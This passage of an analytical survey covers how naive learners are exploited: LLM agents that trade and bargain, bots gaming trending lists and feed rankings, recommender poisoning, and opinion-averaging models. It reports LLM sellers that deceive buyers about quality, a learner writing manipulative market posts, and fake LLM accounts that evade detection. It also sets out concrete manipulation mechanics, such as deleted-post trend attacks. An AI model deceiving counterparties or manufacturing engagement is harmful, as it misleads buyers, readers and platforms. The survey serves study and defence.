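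A bot that did learn from results might have been just as easy to trap. If it had judged tokens by its past profits from them, an unbroken series of wins would have made it trust the fake ones more, much as free items kept the buyer bidding in the repeated auction. To exploit a fixed rule, someone has to find an input that triggers a bad trade, and can then reuse it until somebody changes the rule. A learner may stop falling for the same trick after a few losses, but an exploiter can also shape what it learns before those losses.

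The people who use and run these programs do learn. Mancino and Rezzoli found that 40% of sandwich victims switched to private channels within 60 days. The operator behind the seven Ethereum bots repeatedly replaced one bot with another, and the auctions linked to its victims changed over time. Such adjustments take days or weeks, while the brothers' trap lasted 12 seconds.

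## Language-model agents that trade and bargain

Sandwich bots respond to prices and pending orders. An agent built on a language model can also read news, social media posts and messages from the other party to a deal, so other people and programs can try to influence it through what they write. The agent can write posts and messages too.

### Where these agents are in use

Companies already use such agents to negotiate with suppliers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that other firms' software manages purchasing negotiations for Boeing and BP. Individual sellers on Xianyu, an online flea market, can use an agent called FishBargain to haggle for them. Business systems often add approval rules, cost checks and human sign-off, which most of the experiments below leave out.

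It is less clear how many language-model agents trade on financial markets, because the lack of data that Goldstein describes applies to them too. The Bank of England's 2025 warning was about future trading models rather than current ones. Individuals face fewer obstacles to using such agents than banks do, especially in crypto, where anyone can connect a program to a market. Crypto traders are also less protected. *When Hallucination Costs Millions* (2025) sets its tests of AI agents in crypto markets partly because gaps in regulation there permit deception that would be illegal in traditional markets.

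### Trading on what others write

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The Dow Jones share index fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes. Trading programs that scanned headlines probably contributed to the fall, though human traders saw the post too.

The hackers needed access to a trusted account, but a trader can also try to move prices by posting its own opinions. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) tested whether a program could learn to do this without being instructed to. His simulation replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight companies and one fund, and a language model wrote social media posts about samples of those orders.

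The target was a program that read a random selection of recent posts about once a minute. It used separate software to label each post positive, neutral or negative, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. It then added up the scores for each label and traded according to the label with the highest total. If it read one positive post scored 0.9 and two negative posts scored 0.6 and 0.5, the negative total would be 1.1 and it would sell. Another positive post scored 0.8 would raise the positive total to 1.7, and the program would buy instead.

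The exploiter was a reinforcement learner that chose two numbers about every 30 seconds. One set how many shares to buy or sell, and the other set a mood between −1 and 1. The system translated the mood into words such as "extremely negative", and a language model wrote a post to match. The learner's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value. Nobody told it what either number did.

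Being able to post raised the learner's average profit by $270 a day, from $533 to $803, while the target's average loss rose by less than $3, from about $17 to $20. Most of the extra profit must therefore have come from trades against the replayed orders, whose owners could not react to anything in the simulation. In Byrd's earlier spoofing experiment, by contrast, the deceived traders lost far more than the spoofer gained.

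The experiment is better evidence that a learner can discover posting as a tool than of how much it can earn by posting. Profits rose for seven of the nine securities, but for most of them the profits varied by more than $1,000 between trials, so chance may explain part of the average increase. Byrd also measured profits on the same hour of trading that the learner had trained on. The target followed a fixed rule, so it could never learn to distrust the posts. Byrd suggests replacing it with a learner to find out how much manipulation would make such a trader ignore the feed.

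The posts, written by language models, showed little understanding of what they described. In one, the learner's model accused other traders of trying to "pump and dump" the stock and mentioned a sale of 10,000 shares that never happened.

### When a steady score means little

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TraderBench*, manipulated prices instead of text. They tested 12 language models, one of them a second time with extended reasoning, which makes 13 in all. Each model traded cryptocurrencies using four versions of historical market data:

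- the original prices
- prices with random errors of about 2% and occasional false surges in trading volume
- prices with altered trends, including moves that seem to break out of the usual range but don't last
- prices with false signals aimed at common trading rules, such as buying when a short-term average rises above a long-term one

The score, out of 100, combines total return, return relative to risk, the share of winning trades and the largest loss from a peak. The table shows four of the models.

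| Model | Original prices | Random errors | Altered trends | False signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32.9 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |

Grok 4.1 Fast looks robust, and six other models had similarly steady scores, between 32 and about 34. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these models hardly traded, or bought once and held on. An agent that keeps all its money in cash ends up with the same amount whatever happens to prices, so false signals can't hurt it, and its steady score is no evidence that it can recognize manipulation. Yuan and colleagues infer the lack of trading from the scores, and counting each agent's trades would give stronger evidence. Extended reasoning made almost no difference to the score of the model they tested twice.

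The results for GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Kimi-K2.5 are more encouraging, because these models scored between about 46 and 49 in every version and apparently did trade. Gemma3-27B earned the best score with the original prices but lost 28 points when the prices contained random errors. It lost only 7.5 points to false signals aimed at trading rules, so it seems to have been more vulnerable to noise than to deception. These differences may not be reliable, since each model ran only once on a handful of crypto tasks.

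The manipulation was also fixed in advance, and nobody in the simulation profited from it. An attacker that could practise against one of these agents, as researchers did against Go programs, might find failures that this test would miss.

### Bargaining with a weaker agent

An agent can also cost its owner money by bargaining badly. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate over real products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both sides knew the retail price. The buyer had a budget, and the seller had an estimate of the wholesale cost. They could exchange messages for up to 30 rounds.

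Zhu and colleagues compared prices in 39 negotiations that every pairing below completed. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and the others as weak.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average price | Difference from two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | $1,423,090 | |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | $1,452,699 | +$29,609 (2.1%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | $1,438,834 | +$15,744 (1.1%) |
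| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | $1,221,980 | −$201,110 (14.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | $1,325,570 | −$97,520 (6.9%) |

The dollar amounts are large because the products include real estate, and a few expensive properties could strongly affect the averages. A weak agent cost sellers much more than it cost buyers. Because the seller has to cover its costs, a 14% lower price cuts its profit by more than 14%.

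Some agents made mistakes even without a clever opponent. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in about 8% as a seller, compared with 1.7% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Buyers with larger budgets also bargained less, despite instructions to get the lowest possible price. Other negotiations ran to the 30-round limit because the buyer kept asking for a discount after the seller had stated its lowest price.

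One of the failures looks more like exploitation. Some buyers with a budget 20% above the retail price paid more than that price. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller often asked early on how much the buyer could spend. Many buyers answered, despite an instruction not to reveal their budget unless necessary, and the seller then raised its offer towards that figure. For example, a buyer with $1,200 to spend on a $1,000 laptop might agree to pay $1,150. It could have avoided the loss just by comparing the offer with the retail price, which it had access to.

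Newer models also differ in bargaining skill. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Each agent had $100 to spend and acted without further human input. The employees carried out the trades from only one market, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel markets, each employee had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

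Opus sold the same item for an average of $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, in markets where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect.

The employees did not seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. The participants were volunteers from one AI company trading with colleagues. Anthropic notes that agents working for businesses might have very different incentives, and that some might plant hidden instructions for other agents to read.

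*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) compared six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In one game, an item cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer, so any price in between benefited both. Each model played 20 games against each of the six, including itself, in both roles. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but a weak buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles.

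The opening offer also correlated strongly with the final price. Ríos and colleagues varied the item's cost and value, then measured both prices relative to the range that would benefit both sides. When each model played against itself, the correlation was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 would mean that a higher opening always came with a higher final price. The sellers' openings clustered around round numbers such as 50, whatever the item had cost. An opponent who knew these habits might be able to exploit them, but nobody in the experiment tried to learn how.

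### Sellers that say they will cheat

Online marketplaces use ratings to discourage dishonest sellers, but a seller that is about to leave has little reason to protect its reputation. Human sellers respond to this change in incentives too. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left.

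Their own experiment ran a ten-round market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all using GPT-4o. The market set the prices, and buyers learned a product's true quality only after paying. The table shows what each side gained from a sale.

| Product | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly described | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, honestly described | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, described as high | $6 | −$4 |

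In each round, the researchers interviewed the sellers without storing the conversation in the sellers' memory. In one question, they asked each seller to imagine that the market was about to close and that the seller's reputation would then disappear. In every interview, the seller said it would switch to low quality. But the only answers offered were maximizing profit with low quality or remaining honest, and the imagined situation favoured cheating. When the researchers asked about the delay before new ratings became visible, only 16% of answers favoured acting dishonestly.

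The sellers cheated much less than their answers suggest. On average, 45.8 of the 357 sales per run were false, or about 13%. These sales left buyers $183 worse off than if they had not bought the products. The paper also reports 131.6 false listings per run, about 26% of the total, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that buyers bought everything on offer. The exact rate is therefore uncertain.

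The sellers supplied an average of at least 13 high-quality products in every round, so they did not all switch to low quality at the end. If all ten had carried out their stated plan, there would have been no high-quality products in the last round. From the second round onwards, they also supplied an average of 10 to 13 low-quality products a round, including honestly described ones. They wrote more about deception in their reasoning in the last three rounds, so they may have considered cheating more often than they cheated.

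Lei and colleagues point out that a seller interested only in profit would have cheated in every round. Buyers bought every product whatever the seller's rating, so bad ratings did not reduce sales. A seller could spend its $18 budget on nine low-quality products and earn $54 by describing them as high quality, compared with $16 from four high-quality ones. The buyers were the naive agents, since they could have avoided the losses by refusing to buy supposedly high-quality products from sellers with bad ratings.

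Cheating fell in a second version of the market, where a seller could back its claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer who received a low-quality product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. Losing the deposit turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. False sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, and buyers and sellers both earned more on average.

The amount of cheating also depended on other details of the market. When sellers could exchange messages, they made fewer than ten false sales per run even without deposits, although the researchers had posted alarming messages about fees, debts or falling prices. When the posted message was about a price war, deposits made little difference (8.0 false sales per run with them, 9.8 without). All these figures come from five runs of each version with a single model.

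### Exploitation or incompetence?

A strong agent may beat a weak one by exploiting its habits, or because the weak one makes mistakes that would cost it money against anyone. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents were not very good at exploiting information about an opponent. The Salesforce researchers had language models negotiate the price, colour, warranty and seven other terms of a car purchase. In some negotiations, an agent received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

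Each agent's result was scored from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal). The table shows the average scores across completed deals, out of 100 negotiations in each condition.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
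| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The information hardly helped the buyer and seems to have hurt the seller. In their written reasoning, the agents usually identified the other side's main priorities correctly, but they often conceded those points without getting anything valuable in return. A good negotiator who learned that a buyer badly wanted a longer warranty would offer it in exchange for a higher price, but these sellers tended to ask for little or nothing.

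Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to state what it would give and what it wanted in return before making an offer. This did not make the final deals more efficient, and when both sides knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price. The main results come from one model, Qwen3-235B, and a second set of experiments used DeepSeek-R1, so stronger models may make better use of what they know.

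Liang and Xu's results suggest that more capable models avoid the most obvious mistakes. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which the buyer knew the likely demand for a product and the seller did not. The least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and 0.0% for the most capable. Those losses look like incompetence, because an agent that knew the payoffs could have avoided them whatever its opponent did.

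Capability had less effect on how the two sides divided the gains. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The most capable Qwen model kept only 27% when it sold to models from other companies. A buyer who found out that a supplier used Qwen could exploit this by holding out for a larger share. But a company can change the outcome considerably by rewriting its agent's instructions. The level of patience set in each side's instructions explained 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design produced.

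Most of the losses in these bargaining experiments therefore seem to come from incompetence. The clearest exceptions are the buyers who revealed their budgets and those who kept buying falsely described products. However, none of these experiments trained an agent to exploit a particular opponent, as Piche and colleagues did in the coin-dividing game. An agent can lose more money from its mistakes once someone has a reason to study them.

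Simple software can block a purchase above the budget or a sale below cost, and Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models. It is harder to protect an owner from an acceptable deal that could have been much better. A profit check would not have flagged the $38 offer for the broken bike as $27 too low.

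## Bots and the algorithms that rank posts

On a social network, the exploiter usually wants attention, and a ranking algorithm determines who gets it. The algorithm predicts which posts readers will react to, shows those posts more widely, and learns from the reactions. It is a naive learner if it treats every reaction as evidence of what readers like, even though someone may have produced the reaction to influence the ranking. Bots (accounts run by software) can produce reactions cheaply and in large numbers. This manipulation harms readers and the authors whose posts are shown less as a result.

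### How posts get their scores

The network X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its main feed. A model predicts how likely a reader is to engage with a post in various ways, and the score that X (2026) describes is a weighted combination of those predictions:

score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

Twitter also published its weights in 2023. Messing reports in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* that they were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 27 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the author answered. Suppose the model gives a post a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a retweet, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of an answered reply. Its score is 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.27 + 0.15, or 0.48. Doubling the chance of a like would add only 0.05, while doubling the chance of a reply would add 0.27.

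Someone who knows how much weight the algorithm gives each type of reaction knows which fake reactions will raise a post the most. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* mentions this risk but notes that platforms change their weights often. Negative feedback, such as marking a post "not interested", also had a high weight, so annoyed readers could push a post back down.

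### What a few hundred early reactions can do

Suppose a simpler algorithm estimates the share of viewers who react to a post as

estimate = (20 + reactions) / (1,000 + views)

The platform initially estimates that 2% of viewers will react to a new post, as if 20 of 1,000 earlier viewers had reacted. It shows the post to 1,000 people as a trial, then keeps showing it as long as the estimate is above 5%. The table shows what happens if 300 bots also view and react to the post during the trial.

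| Share of real viewers who react | Estimate after the trial, without bots | Estimate after the trial, with bots | Further real views with bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 14.3% | 5,375 |
| 3% | 2.5% | 15.2% | 11,750 |
| 6% | 4.0% | 16.5% | no limit |

None of these posts would have passed the trial without bots. With them, the post in the middle row reaches 11,750 more people before the estimate falls back to 5%, and about 350 of those people react. The bots do nothing after the trial. Like the buyer that kept bidding because it had received free items, the algorithm relies on an old record after conditions have changed, although here real reactions eventually correct the estimate.

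The post in the last row stays above the threshold because 6% of real viewers react to it. Without false reactions, it would have failed the trial only because 1,000 views were too few to outweigh the low starting estimate. False reactions therefore help a post most if real users would have liked it had they seen it.

The exploiter only has to know that early reactions count and roughly how many are needed. Real feeds are probably harder to steer than this one. X's model predicts separately for each reader, so bot reactions may have little effect on what it shows readers whose habits differ from the bots'.

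### Trends made from deleted posts

Twitter's list of trending topics was an easier target, because everyone in a region saw much the same list. Twitter said it looked at how many posts used a phrase, how varied the posts and their authors were, and whether the volume had risen above its normal level. This method is closer to a fixed rule than to a learning algorithm, but it also relies on the assumption that posts reflect real interest.

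*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2021) found that bots in Turkey had been exploiting Twitter's list of trending topics since 2015. (Astroturfing means faking a grassroots movement.) Hundreds of accounts would post the same phrase within a few minutes, surrounded by random words such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel", and then delete the posts. The algorithm didn't check whether posts still existed, so the phrase trended anyway. Deleting the posts hid the evidence from readers and let the operators use hijacked accounts without alerting the owners.

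The researchers estimated what share of the daily trends came from these attacks between June and September 2019:

| List | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 47.5% | 26.7% |
| Worldwide | 13.7% | 19.7% |

These figures come from the live platform and are probably too low, since the researchers could see only 1% of all tweets. In about 91% of cases, deleted posts made up at least half of the discussion before the phrase trended, so the bots seem to have created most of these trends rather than boosted existing ones. False trends typically appeared about five minutes after the posts behind them, compared with a median of 63 minutes for other trends.

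The operators needed to know that a short burst of posts was enough and that deleting the posts afterwards made no difference, and they could learn both by trying. They appear to have sold the service to anyone. The same groups of bots promoted rival political parties, and 1,421 of 6,566 false trends in 2019 advertised betting sites.

### Removing the bots but not the flaw

Elmas and colleagues reported the problem to Twitter in July 2019 and June 2020. Twitter removed many of the accounts, but *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) found that the attacks still worked in April 2023. The average share of false trends in Turkey's top five fell to 21% in 2020 and rose to 30% for most of 2021. It dropped to 10% in March 2022 after a large purge, but returned to 20% by November. In February 2023, 200 bots posting within a single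 minute took a phrase to first place in Turkey and eighth worldwide.

The effects of the purges didn't last because the operators had replacement accounts ready. Among the bots still on the platform in 2023, 65% had joined their first attack when the account was more than a year old, and only 14% in the account's first three months. Heavy use didn't make removal more likely, since about 40% of the accounts were gone whether they had taken part in one detected attack or more than 20.

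Platforms also changed how they presented trends. Facebook dropped its trending list in 2018, and in the autumn of 2020 Twitter began adding explanations and sample posts to some trends, partly for the US election. Explanations may help readers judge a trend, but they don't stop bots from creating one. Elmas's measurements end in 2023, so it is unclear whether X has since started checking for deleted posts.

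### How much real activity a false trend attracts

Getting a hashtag onto the trending list brought in fewer real users than the operators' customers may have hoped. In *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion*, Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues (2023) studied 418 of the Turkish hashtags and 75 campaigns in India. They excluded the organized posts and posts by users who could have picked up the hashtag from an account they followed. The remaining posts increased by 60% to 130% within five minutes of a hashtag trending, but this was only about one extra post a minute, and the effect faded quickly.

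The list did carry hashtags to new groups of people. In India, users who apparently found a hashtag through the list introduced it to about 40% of their followers, compared with about 20% for users who had seen it from someone they followed. The study couldn't count people who read about a trend without posting, so it provides little evidence about the effect on readers' beliefs.

Much false activity attracts nobody. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* describes a set of tweets from foreign influence networks, 592,333 of which received no likes. Real users therefore don't reliably take over as they did in the earlier example.

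### False ratings and reviews

Online shops and streaming services often recommend items that people with similar tastes have liked. Fake accounts can exploit this by imitating a group of customers and then praising one product. Researchers call this a shilling attack, or poisoning, because the fake ratings enter the data the recommender learns from.

Suppose a service predicts a reader's rating of a new book by averaging the ratings of people who liked the same novels. Ten of these people gave the book 2 out of 5, so the prediction is 2. If five false accounts also praise those novels and give the new book a 5, the prediction rises to 45/15, or 3. Whoever runs the false accounts has to know what the targeted readers like, which is often easy to guess from public bestseller lists. Some stronger attacks also use the service's internal records of who rated what, which outsiders rarely have.

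In *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could make up for the missing records. They had GPT-4o-mini invent customers who would plausibly want a target product. The model then chose, rated and reviewed other products as each customer would. The reviews mentioned features that those products shared with the target, which could lead the recommender to treat them as similar.

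The experiment used old Amazon data on 3,441 users and 3,569 books, with about 172 false accounts, or 5% of the number of real users. The table shows how often a target book appeared among a user's top ten recommendations, averaged over ten randomly chosen targets.

| Type of recommender | Language-model accounts | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings only, standard | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Ratings only, neural network | 5.5% | 4.4% |
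| Ratings and reviews, combined early | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Ratings and reviews, combined late | 0.6% | 0.6% |

If the service recommended every book equally often, each would appear in the top ten for about 0.3% of users. An attack could make a book very prominent in the standard system, but it had much less effect on systems that also used reviews. The language model helped more with hiding the attack than with strengthening it, since two detection programs were worse at identifying its accounts than those of older attacks. The system also recommended the target book more often to the least active fifth of users than to others, probably because it had little information about their tastes.

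These results come from an offline simulation with a small catalogue. On a service with 10 million customers, 5% would be 500,000 accounts, so the simulation doesn't show that a few language-model accounts could change a large shop's recommendations. Smaller attacks may still work. *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (Li, 2023) reports promising results from a single false profile, also in experiments rather than on a live service.

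*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) studies attackers who don't know which algorithm they face, and *VirusCascade* (2026) studies recommenders that are language-model agents.

### Making a recommender link two items

Bots can also exploit "people who viewed this also viewed" lists. Suppose a popular camera's page lists the ten products that share the most visitors with it, and the tenth shares 150. A little-known tripod with no shared visitors would make the list if 151 bots viewed both pages. Real customers might then follow the link, and their visits would help keep the tripod on the list after the bots stopped.

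This takes no ratings or reviews, but the operator has to know which page attracts the right customers and roughly how many shared visits a listed product has. A very popular page offers more exposure but usually requires more fake visits.

This method has been tested on real services, while most work on poisoning has been tested only in simulation. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) cites earlier research showing that YouTube, Amazon and Google search were vulnerable to false visits of this kind. Those services may have changed their algorithms since then.

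### Buying engagement on live platforms

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), published by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, reports the most recent live test of how easily anyone can buy false reactions. Researchers spent about €250 on likes, comments, shares, views and followers for their own non-political posts on seven platforms. Between September and November 2025, they received over 100,000 false reactions from 30,011 accounts. The table shows how much the platforms removed.

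| Platform | False accounts removed after five weeks | False engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

In the study, platforms removed about 50% of the accounts on average, up from 13% in the previous test in 2024. But removing an account often left its reactions in place, most clearly on VKontakte, a Russian network. The study gives two different figures for how much engagement remained on TikTok. A similar flaw let deleted posts keep influencing Twitter's trends.

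Removal may also come too late. About 76% of the purchased engagement arrived within 72 hours, while a ranking algorithm may decide within minutes or hours whether to show a post more widely. The study found that bought reactions are cheap and often survive for weeks, but it didn't measure whether the algorithms promoted the posts, so it is an inference that these reactions win extra exposure on these platforms.

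### Defences and what they cost newcomers

The simplest remedy for the false trends would be to ignore deleted posts. Elmas and colleagues suggest also penalizing a trend for each deletion. If the penalty were heavy, however, an opponent could suppress a genuine trend by posting its hashtag many times and deleting the posts. Simply ignoring deleted posts avoids this problem. The forum site Reddit seems to do something similar by ranking discussions by their current votes.

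A platform can also give less weight to new accounts. In the earlier example, suppose views and reactions from new accounts count a tenth as much as others. The 300 bots then count as 30, the estimate for the middle post is 80/2,030, or 3.9%, and the attack fails. But the same rule would hurt an honest post whose first 1,000 viewers were newcomers. If 12% of them reacted, its estimate would normally be 7%. With the discount it would be 32/1,100, or 2.9%, and the platform would stop showing the post. Bot operators can get around the rule by waiting for their accounts to age, as the year-old bots in Turkey show, but honest newcomers may leave the platform before then.

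Limits on how often one account can act do little against operators with many accounts. In each of the Turkish attacks, every bot posted the phrase only once. X also lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), but this too works mainly against a few very active accounts. A limit on how quickly a topic can trend would be more effective, since the false trends rose much faster than other trends, but it would also delay real news, such as reports of an earthquake.

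Platforms can also look for identical content. Blaze Media's *'Everything on the internet is fake'* relays an interview with the marketer Joe Lim, who said he had used 65,000 accounts to fake trends for clients and lost 7,000 of them after posting the same video from each. These figures are self-reported. Language models make this check easier to evade because they can write a different text for every account.

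These account checks might not stop real people who act together. Schlessinger and colleagues studied 75 campaigns in India in which volunteers copied prepared messages from shared documents at an agreed time, and 62 of them trended nationally. The repeated messages would be easy to detect, but a strict rule against coordination could also catch ordinary protests and fan clubs.

Making accounts harder to open raises the price of an attack. In the NATO centre's study, a false account cost about 1.3 cents on X and 71.5 cents on VKontakte, which allows registration only through its mobile app. At those prices, the 300 bots in the example would cost about €4 on X and €215 on VKontakte. Stricter checks also burden honest people who have no suitable phone or want to stay anonymous.

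Weighting ratings by trust is more selective, because an account gains influence only as its past ratings prove useful in predicting what others like. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) cites this approach, known as the influence limiter. New accounts then have little effect even in large numbers, including those of honest users. An exploiter can still gain influence by rating honestly for a while before manipulating ratings, or by taking over accounts that are already trusted. Of 1,031 Turkish bots that Elmas and colleagues examined, 486 looked like the accounts of real people, and the researchers suspect that most or all of those were hijacked.

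Abolishing trending lists would remove the target, but this too would hurt newcomers. Schlessinger and colleagues found that users who joined a hashtag through the list were less active and had fewer connections than those who found it through people they followed. Without the list, such users would depend more on a personalized feed that has little information about them.

A platform can instead reduce the reward for exploiting its algorithm. X pays some users a share of its revenue, which gives them a reason to chase reactions. Hutchinson (2026), in *X updates its engagement bait detection*, reports that the company now uses its Grok model to remove accounts from the payment program if they solicit engagement. This doesn't affect manipulators who earn money elsewhere, such as the betting sites that paid for Turkish trends.

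## Bots and those who learn from what they read

Bot operators who use fake engagement to spread a post usually want people to read it, and perhaps to believe it. A reader who accepts each opinion without considering who wrote it or where it came from is a naive learner. A chatbot that answers questions from whatever web pages it finds can make the same mistake.

### Averaging the opinions of others

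The standard model of naive learning in economics comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. Each person's opinion is a number. In every round, each person replaces it with a weighted average of the opinions they listen to:

new opinion of person i = Σ wᵢⱼ × opinion of person j

The weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each person and never change. This rule can work well. If 1,000 people start with independent, unbiased guesses and listen to everyone equally, they all hold the average guess after one round, and its typical error is about 1/32 that of a single guess. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, proved that a large society reaches the truth in this way if and only if the most influential person's share of the influence shrinks to zero as the society grows.

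A bot that never changes its opinion violates this condition. If everyone listens to it, directly or through others, and nobody else is equally stubborn, everyone eventually adopts its opinion, however little weight they give it.

An honest source that never changes can hold the bot back. Suppose two people, A and B, are discussing a false claim, where 1 means certainly true and 0 means certainly false. A gives 10% weight to a bot at 1 and the rest to B. B gives 5% weight to an honest source at 0 and the rest to A. Their opinions stop changing when

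A = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × B

B = 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × A

Substituting the second equation into the first gives A = 0.1 + 0.855 × A, so A is 0.1/0.145, or about 0.69, and B is about 0.66. The table shows how A and B reach these values if both start out certain that the claim is false.

| Round | A's opinion | B's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
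| 10 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Long run | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Both end up thinking the claim is probably true, although B never reads the bot. The result depends mainly on the ratio of the weight A gives the bot to the weight B gives the honest source. If those weights were 1% and 0.5%, both would settle at about 0.67, but they would take about 92 rounds to get halfway there instead of 9.

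A and B are vulnerable because they count the same source many times. In round 2, B's opinion rises because A has read the bot. In round 3, A's opinion rises again because B now partly agrees, although B agrees only because of A. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to account for repetition "persuasion bias". They show that it makes a person's influence depend on how well connected they are as well as on their accuracy. A bot operator therefore gains more by reaching one person with many listeners than by reaching several with none.

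### Honest sources and sophisticated learners

*When is Society Susceptible to Manipulation?* (Mostagir, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2021) adds news to this model. Each person forms a belief from the news they receive and averages it with other people's opinions. A manipulator can pay to mix false stories into some people's news, and those people can't tell which stories are false. A few honest people know the truth and never change their minds.

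How much protection the honest people provide depends on who listens to whom. Suppose everyone listens to everyone, and each ordinary person gives their own news the same weight as any other person's opinion. If false stories dominate all the news and there are m honest people, every ordinary person's belief in the falsehood settles at

1 / (m + 1)

With four honest people, this is 1/5, whether the network has a hundred members or a million. Other ordinary people's opinions only repeat the news and the honest people's views, so each person effectively weighs their own news against four honest voices.

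Honest people help much less in a sparse network. Suppose people form a chain in which each gives half their weight to their own news and half to the person before them, and an honest person stands at the start. The manipulator sends false news to the next three people, whose belief in the falsehood settles at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The two after them read only accurate news, but their belief still settles at about 0.44 and 0.22. If the falsehood is that a vaccine is dangerous, and a 20% belief in it is enough to put people off, the manipulator misleads five people by targeting three. Mostagir and colleagues show that in a ring of this kind, the number of honest people needed to protect the network grows in proportion to its size, and they have to be evenly spaced. Even a network in which half the members are honest can be vulnerable if the honest members mostly talk to one another.

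Scepticism about the news does not always help, because people who discount their own news rely more on others, who may have been misled. In the model, a society whose members rely almost entirely on their own news is hard to manipulate, because the manipulator has to pay to reach each of them. If they become somewhat more sceptical of that news, manipulation can increase, since falsehoods then spread from person to person for free. But when false stories cost almost nothing to send, more scepticism always improves people's beliefs. This case is probably more relevant to bots, which are cheap.

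More sophisticated learners can resist if they know which sources are independent and which might be trying to mislead them. In the example of A and B, someone who knew the whole network would see only two original sources and would ask which was more reliable. Without that knowledge, sophistication can make learners easier to mislead. In *Learning in a Post-Truth World*, Mostagir and Siderius (2022) show that people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard of rational inference, can be more likely to fall for misinformation than people who average opinions.

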